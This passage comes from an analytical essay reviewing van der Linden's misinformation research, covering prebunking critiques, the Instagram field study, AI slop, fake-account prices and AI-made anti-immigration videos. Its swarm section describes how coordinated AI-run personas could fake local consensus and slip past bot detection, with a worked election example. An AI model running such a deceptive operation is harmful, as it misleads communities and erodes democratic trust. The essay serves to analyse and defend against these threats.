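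The Pulitzer Center's *You Won't Believe This* (2024), a feature by Kai Kupferschmidt that also ran in Science, sets out Pennycook's argument and van der Linden's reply. Van der Linden called the concern valid, but said that people's judgement improves as they learn several markers of misinformation, and that they would be right to find an alarmist headline in a reputable newspaper a little less credible. With the second point he concedes much of the argument, since the headline in Pennycook's example was accurate.

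Pennycook's objection is strongest if misinformation is rare and weakest on van der Linden's broad definition, under which more content counts as misinformation. Suppose a woman reads 100 items, five of them false. If training helps her catch one more false item but makes her wrongly doubt two true ones, she ends up worse off. If 25 of the items were misleading and training helped her catch five more, the benefit would outweigh the same two mistakes. A 2025 meta-analysis that van der Linden co-wrote addresses the objection more directly. It found that inoculation helps people tell manipulative from honest content without making them unduly sceptical of honest content.

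Kupferschmidt also reports a large comparison of remedies. Researchers from rival camps, including van der Linden's collaborator Lewandowsky, randomly assigned more than 33,000 people to one of nine interventions or to none, then had them rate true, false and misleading headlines. Thomas Wood, a political scientist, said of the results, "All of them work a little bit, but none of them work that well." Inoculation discouraged people from sharing misinformation better than about half the other interventions did, and helped them tell true from false about as well as the rest. In another experiment, from Pennycook's group, an inoculation video taught people to recognise emotional manipulation but didn't improve their ability to tell real news from fake unless the researchers added a reminder to think about accuracy.

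The effects of prebunking usually fade, as van der Linden told Santhanam (2021) in *How 'prebunking' can fight fast-moving vaccine lies*. But *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, a field study that van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues published in January 2026, seems to show a much longer-lasting effect. In February 2025, their 19-second advertisement about emotional manipulation reached 375,597 Instagram users in Britain aged 18 to 34. It used a fake headline, "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer", as a weakened dose of misinformation. The team then polled people who had watched the advertisement and a control group, and got 403 answers from each.

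The poll showed one headline and asked which technique it used. Of those who had seen the video, 59.6 per cent answered correctly, compared with 38.2 per cent of the control group, a difference of 21 percentage points. Five months later the team polled the two groups again, probably reaching different people, and the difference was 22 points.

Instagram allows only one question with two possible answers, which here were "fearmongering" and "false dilemma". Someone who remembered only that the advertisement was about scary headlines could pick the right one, yet even the viewers did only about ten points better than chance. The poll included no honest headline, so someone who had started to see fearmongering everywhere would also have answered correctly. This is the side effect that worries Pennycook. One such question can show that viewers connected a headline with the lesson they had just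 watched, but not that they became better judges of news. The team didn't measure what viewers believed or shared.

The comparison between the groups has a more serious weakness. Instagram doesn't let researchers assign users at random, so the team used birth months, with people born in April, July or October as the controls. This would have been a decent substitute if the team had polled everyone in the other group, but it polled only users who had watched at least half the video, about 12 per cent of those it reached. People who watch that much of an advertisement about manipulation are probably more interested in the subject than people who scroll past, and the control group contained both kinds. The viewers also responded to the poll at a higher rate, 0.85 per cent against 0.34 per cent for the controls.

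This could also explain the five-month result. If the viewers were more attentive to begin with, the gap would not fade, because it would not depend on their remembering the lesson. Van der Linden and his co-authors acknowledge most of these limits, including the possibility that more motivated people answered the follow-up. Google's Jigsaw unit, which had helped plan the campaign, paid for the study.

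If the whole difference was real but the advertisement did nothing for people who scrolled past, the average gain across everyone it reached would be 12 per cent of 21 points, or about two and a half points. The advertisement might still be worth buying at $8.25 per thousand showings, but that gain is much smaller than 21 points.

Pennycook's last complaint is that psychological remedies are "Band-Aid stuff" when the problem is how the platforms work. Van der Linden largely agrees. He told Kupferschmidt that companies such as Meta ask him to fix the problem without hurting engagement, that "their business model sucks", and that society will also need hard structural solutions.

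### Censorship and political bias

The charge of censorship came mainly from Jim Jordan, the Republican congressman whom van der Linden had criticised in his January 2024 op-ed. Jordan's committee had concluded that the government and technology companies colluded with researchers to silence conservatives. The CBS programme 60 Minutes examined the charge in March 2024, and CBS News' *Supreme Court grapples with online First Amendment rights* transcribes the broadcast. The correspondent, Lesley Stahl, repeatedly challenged Jordan. Kate Starbird, a University of Washington researcher whose group had reported election falsehoods to the platforms, denied the charge and said that Twitter had acted on only about 30 per cent of the reports, mostly by adding labels.

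Van der Linden wasn't in the broadcast, but Stahl interviewed him for an online companion piece, CBS News' *How "prebunking" misinformation works*, in which nobody accuses him of anything. He explained his method and said the political fight had made companies nervous even about prebunking, which he called "the lowest hanging fruit" since it only helps people identify manipulation.

He has a good answer to the charge, at least for his own work. Showing people a video about a Star Wars quarrel doesn't remove any posts or push a view on immigration. The op-ed in The Conversation calls inoculation "free speech-empowering" for this reason, and describes a game that uses an argument about pineapple on pizza as its weakened dose. But the Department of Homeland Security commissioned that game, and people who distrust the government may not want the government to teach them to recognise propaganda,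 even with a harmless example.

He also defended researchers who did report posts. In the January op-ed in Scientific American, he responded to a claim that researchers had colluded to censor 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. They had collected that many for analysis and flagged about 3,000 as possible violations of Twitter's rules. This rebuts the 22 million figure, but a critic who thinks academics should not flag any posts for removal would still object to the 3,000.

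The charge of political bias is harder to answer. Most of the culprits in van der Linden's op-eds are on the American right, but Starbird told Stahl that research across the board had found more misinformation from Trump's supporters in 2020. If so, choosing examples equally from both sides would be misleading. In May 2025, van der Linden and McIntyre responded in Time to the related complaint that fact-checkers are biased, which Mark Zuckerberg had given as his reason for ending Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States. They grant that an individual fact-checker may be biased but say that research strongly refutes the charge against the industry as a whole. They also say that misinformation can be tackled without censorship.

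Another passage of the article, which also circulated online as *How to address misinformation* (2025), is much less persuasive. It says that authoritarian leaders cultivate people who, willingly or inadvertently, defend their agenda by undermining research on misinformation. Its examples are the arguments that misinformation can't be defined, that it distracts from the real problem, and that fighting it amounts to censorship. Van der Linden had good reason to be alarmed. Salon (2025) reported that the National Science Foundation cancelled hundreds of grants for research in the field after an order from Trump on "ending federal censorship". But the first two arguments are roughly those of Silver, Williams and Mercier, and whether they are right doesn't depend on who finds them useful. The CSMaP essay also condemns the political attacks on researchers, but rejects the inference that defending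 democracy means defending the field's current approach.

### How hard interviewers pressed him

Most of van der Linden's interviewers wanted him to explain his ideas, not defend them. Yuhas asked how he came to compare misinformation to a virus. In *A vaccine for disinformation*, The Ink credits his team with being the first to demonstrate that online misinformation has real effects, the point Mercier disputes, and then asks him to define his terms.

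*For me, it's just about telling complicated, grey area human stories* (Ronson and van der Linden, 2024) is a conversation between van der Linden and the journalist Jon Ronson, published in The Psychologist in March 2024. Van der Linden asks many of the questions, about how Ronson gets conspiracy theorists to talk and how hard he challenges them. He himself raises the only criticism of prebunking in the conversation, which is that it doesn't change people's minds on specific issues. He answers that people who distrust fact-checkers still dislike being manipulated, so teaching them to recognize manipulation techniques is a first step they will accept.

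AI doesn't come up in the edited transcript of that conversation, in Robson's interview, or in the debate with Mercier, where van der Linden faced his toughest questioning. The Ink's introduction lists AI-driven disinformation among the topics, but it already calls this an "increasing threat". Mercier's argument about demand would have been a good challenge to that view. If people mostly consume falsehoods that fit what they already believe, it isn't obvious why AI-made ones should change many minds. Borel spoke to both men a month after the American election but didn't ask about this.

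## AI-made videos, fake accounts and AI swarms in the appearances of 2025 and 2026

In his WIRED article of January 2024, van der Linden worried mostly about single messages, such as a fake headline, a deepfake of a politician or an advertisement written for one reader. In 2025 and 2026 he wrote more about the volume of content and fake identities, co-writing an article on large amounts of cheaply made AI content, a study of the market in fake accounts, and a policy paper on AI swarms, which are groups of AI-run accounts that act together and pass for independent people.

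### AI slop

"Slop" is cheap, low-quality AI content that people post to attract clicks. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and Kyrychenko (2025), in *What is AI slop?*, begin with a Reddit post that asks whether the writer was wrong to expose a husband's affair. The post got 6,200 upvotes and more than 900 comments. They think AI very likely wrote it, because it has stock phrases, too many quotation marks and a plot designed to cause outrage.

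They then say that AI can cheaply produce election misinformation that readers can't tell from human writing, and that Russia, China and Iran spend considerable sums on AI-driven influence operations. But they add that the effectiveness of these operations "is up for debate". One study found that Russia's 2016 social media campaign was ineffective, while another found that it predicted Trump's polling figures. Their assessment is more cautious than the WIRED article.

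In the passage on remedies, the authors write that they "would love to end on a positive note" with practical advice, but that many users are leaving for invite-only groups. They doubt that labels on AI content work well, and say that research on training people to spot deepfakes is at an early stage. Surprisingly, they don't mention prebunking, which van der Linden and Jon Roozenbeek, a Cambridge psychologist, have worked on together for years. Some slop plays on emotion, one of the six techniques in their Bad News game. But much of the harm they describe comes from volume, and someone who recognises the trick still has to scroll past the slop to find real news.

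### The price of a fake account

To open an account on most platforms, a user has to enter a code texted to a phone number. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards receive these codes and sell them to people who want fake accounts. Van der Linden and three co-authors tracked the prices for a year in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025).

According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the team identified 17 vendors, narrowed them to the ten with the most web traffic, and used four at a time to build a price index covering more than 500 platforms in every country. Between July 2024 and July 2025, the average price of a verification was $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and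 Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules.

When the team tried to verify American Facebook accounts with purchased codes, one large vendor's codes worked 21 per cent of the time and another's more than 90 per cent. If a vendor charged 26 cents per code and gave no refunds for failures, a working account would cost about $1.24 at the first rate and 29 cents at the second. Both prices are low, and Roozenbeek called the costs "absolutely trivial" in a Reuters report that The Jerusalem Post ran.

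The researchers also looked at prices in the 30 days before 61 national elections. The price of a verification rose by an average of 12 per cent on Telegram and 15 per cent on WhatsApp, but they found no such rise on Facebook or Instagram. They think this is because Telegram and WhatsApp show users' phone numbers, so anyone running an influence campaign there needs local ones, whereas a Facebook account registered in Russia can post about an American election without most users noticing. That is plausible, but the team didn't observe who was buying. Scammers might also be busier around elections, or vendors might charge more because they expect demand.

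Science headlined its news story on the study "Want to sway an election? Here's how much fake online accounts cost". The study measured the price of the accounts. It did not measure what anyone did with them, whether voters changed their minds, or the use of AI. In the university's announcement, Roozenbeek says that generative AI makes bots more persuasive and harder to spot, while van der Linden talks about money, calling knowledge of the costs "the first step to dismantling the business model behind misinformation".

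Counting fake accounts has an advantage over much of his earlier work, because nobody needs to decide which posts are misleading. The proposed remedies are also different, as the team wants governments to regulate SIM cards and suggests that platforms label each account with its country of origin. However, many vendors already help customers get round such labels.

### How an AI swarm would work

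*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes the next step, in which software runs the fake accounts with little human help. Science published the paper on 22 January, seven months after the authors posted an open version, and the Guardian covered it that month. Van der Linden is one of 22 authors, as is Gordon Pennycook, who had argued against him at Harvard. All but the two lead authors and Cha appear in alphabetical order, so van der Linden's place near the end doesn't indicate how much he contributed.

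The paper defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms.

Suppose someone wants a town to distrust its election office. The software maps the town's online groups and picks the ones most likely to listen. It creates accounts for a few hundred invented residents, including a nurse, an angler and a father with children at the local school, who chat about everyday things for months. Then the nurse mentions an odd delay at the count, the angler claims to have heard something similar, and the father asks why nobody is looking into it. The software checks which version of the story gets the most replies and gives it to the other accounts.

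A deepfake is a single item, so a fact-checker can establish that a politician never said those words, and a platform can delete the video. When fake accounts pose as a town's residents, no single post has to be provably false. The accounts deceive people by making it look as if real residents had reached the same view separately. UBC's *AI swarms could hijack democracy—without anyone noticing* (2026), an article from a co-author's university, calls this "synthetic consensus". People often have good reason to trust a view that many others have reached independently, but if one operator runs a hundred accounts, their agreement should count as no more than one opinion.

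Older botnets also faked agreement, but they repeated the same text on rigid schedules, and detection software caught them by looking for accounts too similar to be independent. A language model can give each account its own slang, opinions and posting hours. *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, by Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, describes a swarm as acting "less like a megaphone and more like a coordinated social organism".

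The paper is a policy article, not an experiment, and gives no example of a complete swarm operating. It describes the ways swarms could cause harm as "conditional claims that may materialize". Some components of a swarm already exist. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that language models will be trained on them. The slop article describes about 1,100 fake accounts on X that posted machine-written text, mostly about cryptocurrency, and liked and reposted one another. The researchers who found these accounts also built a detection tool, which failed to identify them as fake.

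There is less evidence that a swarm would change many minds. The paper says that language models have shifted deep-seated beliefs in the laboratory, but the experiment it cites used a chatbot to talk people out of conspiracy theories in one-to-one conversations. It did not test whether a swarm of accounts could persuade a community of something false.

Van der Linden and his co-authors acknowledge that 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content from Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, and that it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that AI removes the limits on cost, speed and experimentation that held back human operators. It may, but if the operation failed because its posts hardly reached anyone else, writing them faster won't help by itself. A swarm would have to get into groups that the Russian accounts never reached, and hold their attention. Some of the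 co-authors have since written about the risks for Africa in Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues' *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026). Van der Linden did not co-write that paper.

### The anti-immigration videos

In May 2026, the BBC's Panorama programme and its Top Comment podcast traced several pages that posted AI-made videos against immigration to Britain. The operator of one page, "Great British People", claimed to be in Yorkshire but was in Sri Lanka, according to Daily FT's *BBC links Sri Lanka to AI anti-immigration content targeting UK* (2026). Other operators were in countries including Vietnam, the Maldives and the United States. The videos showed a crying pensioner, Parliament enforcing sharia law, and British cities in 2050 full of rubbish and unrest.

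Van der Linden commented on the investigation as an outside expert. The Sri Lankan newspaper Daily Mirror (2026) quotes him calling the activity a "new evolution". He also told the BBC that AI fakers buy accounts originally set up in Britain, according to *Do you think you spot AI content easier than your parents do?*, an article in the British children's newspaper First News.

According to the BBC's evidence, people ran these pages, so they were not a swarm. Many of the pages had covered other subjects, such as American politics, before their operators found that immigration brought in more engagement and advertising money. That supports van der Linden's emphasis on the business model. The investigators used Facebook's own tools, spelling checks and interviews to locate the operators. These methods don't show how many viewers thought the videos were real or changed their views on immigration.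 Scenes set in 2050 are hard to fact-check because they contain no claim about anything that has happened.

### Interviews, talks and headlines

AI was less prominent when van der Linden spoke about his work in general. He discussed prebunking, the Bad News game and the need for stronger regulation of platforms in an October 2025 episode of The We Society, the journalist Will Hutton's podcast for the Academy of Social Sciences. The description of the episode, Academy of Social Sciences' *Inoculating the mind* (2025), doesn't mention AI.

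Two months later, he talked for 56 minutes on the podcast Misguided about inoculation, his career and the price study. According to the episode's description, AI makes large-scale fake activity even cheaper. The host, Matthew Facciani, describes him as "cautiously optimistic", which was also his mood in the 2023 interviews. Neither description includes an objection from the host.

His speaker biography for the 2025 SXSW London festival lists misinformation, conspiracy theories, extremism and radicalization among his interests, but not AI. The titles on his lab's pages of television appearances and talks and radio interviews don't mention AI either. The lab also lists four items from Big Think, a website known for short expert talks. They date from 2017 and 2019, and their titles concern climate change, science denial, fake news and helping others.

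The press list of the Cambridge Social Decision-Making Lab offers a rough measure of how the emphasis changed. These are the counts after removing two entries that appear twice:

| Year | Headlines | Naming AI or deepfakes | Naming a social media ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 22 | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| 2026, to June | 14 | 3 | 4 |

The three headlines about AI in 2026 are from a Guardian report on AI swarms, a BBC report on the anti-immigration videos, and a BBC report on a police campaign against deepfakes. The lab lists no research of its own on that campaign.

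The increase in headlines mentioning AI from 2025 to 2026 is small, and two fewer in 2026 would have erased it. Editors write headlines to suit the news, not to reflect an interviewee's interests, and a story with "AI" in its title may include only one sentence from van der Linden. The count also leaves out the three December headlines about fake accounts, even though AI was part of that discussion, and the lab chooses what to list.

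Academic titles are a somewhat better guide because he and his co-authors choose them. In the Cambridge Social Decision-Making Lab's *Publications*, the 2023 and 2024 titles about AI concern its use as a research tool. One title from 2025 links AI to extremism, and three of the 16 from 2026 mention AI or language models, including one on AI's effect on science. These titles also suggest a growing interest in AI, though most of his research is still about other things.

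In the first half of 2026, the press asked him more about children than about AI. Four of the 14 headlines are about social media bans, and two more are about the gap between children and parents online and lawsuits against addictive platforms. He set out his own position on bans in an article titled "Social media bans for teens lack evidence".

### AI as a writer of prebunks

Van der Linden still supports prebunking, his original remedy. His lab's 2026 papers include tests of inoculation videos in 12 EU countries and on Instagram. But the swarm paper lists prebunking as one measure among many, after detection software, public audits, stronger identity checks and cuts to the profits from manipulation. There, prebunking is intended to help people "spot the fingerprints of AI swarms".

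It isn't clear what fingerprints a reader could see. According to the same paper, users often can't tell sophisticated bots from real people, and only a platform or a researcher can compare the thousands of accounts needed to spot a swarm's patterns. Prebunking could still teach people that apparent agreement online may be fake. But another risk described in the paper is that people may start to mistake one another for bots, and that some operators would welcome the confusion. Pennycook has a similar worry, that training makes people distrust honest sources.

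Van der Linden suggested in 2023 that AI might be more useful for producing prebunks. The swarm paper proposes clearly labelled AI agents that could "inoculate communities against emerging threats", but warns that defensive agents may be the most dangerous of its countermeasures, because a government could use them to suppress dissent. It also discusses "model immunization", the idea that AI systems themselves should learn to recognise manipulation. Van der Linden and Yara Kyrychenko, a co-author of the slop article, put the same idea in the title of a 2026 paper, "Large language models need immunisation against misinformation".

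Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis and Caltech tested prebunks written by AI, as Savat (2026) describes in *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds*. Before the 2024 American election, they assigned each of 4,293 registered voters one of five rumours on subjects such as voter fraud or election hacking. Some first read a short AI-written article that addressed the rumour, and others read one about remote work. Everyone then read an article promoting the rumour, adapted from the right-wing site Breitbart.

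Confidence in the rumour rose by an average of 0.43 points on a ten-point scale among people who had not read the prebunk, and fell slightly among those who had. The difference was smaller but still present a week later. The preprint, *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024), also reports that the prebunks taught people true facts about elections and raised their confidence in national elections in the short term.

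This is fact-based inoculation, which van der Linden had called hard to scale. AI can now do much of the writing. After experts refined the instructions, AI-written prebunks worked as well without further human review as with it. The study compared unreviewed AI articles with reviewed ones, so it doesn't show that AI writes better prebunks than people do.

Writing the prebunks was only part of the difficulty. Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation* (2026) presents the team's tool as a way to prebunk rumours in real time, but by the time anyone notices a rumour, some voters have already heard it, and for them the article is a debunk. The experiment also showed people the prebunk just before the rumour. Outside a study, people have to choose to read it, and most people reached by van der Linden's Instagram advertisement watched less than half of it.
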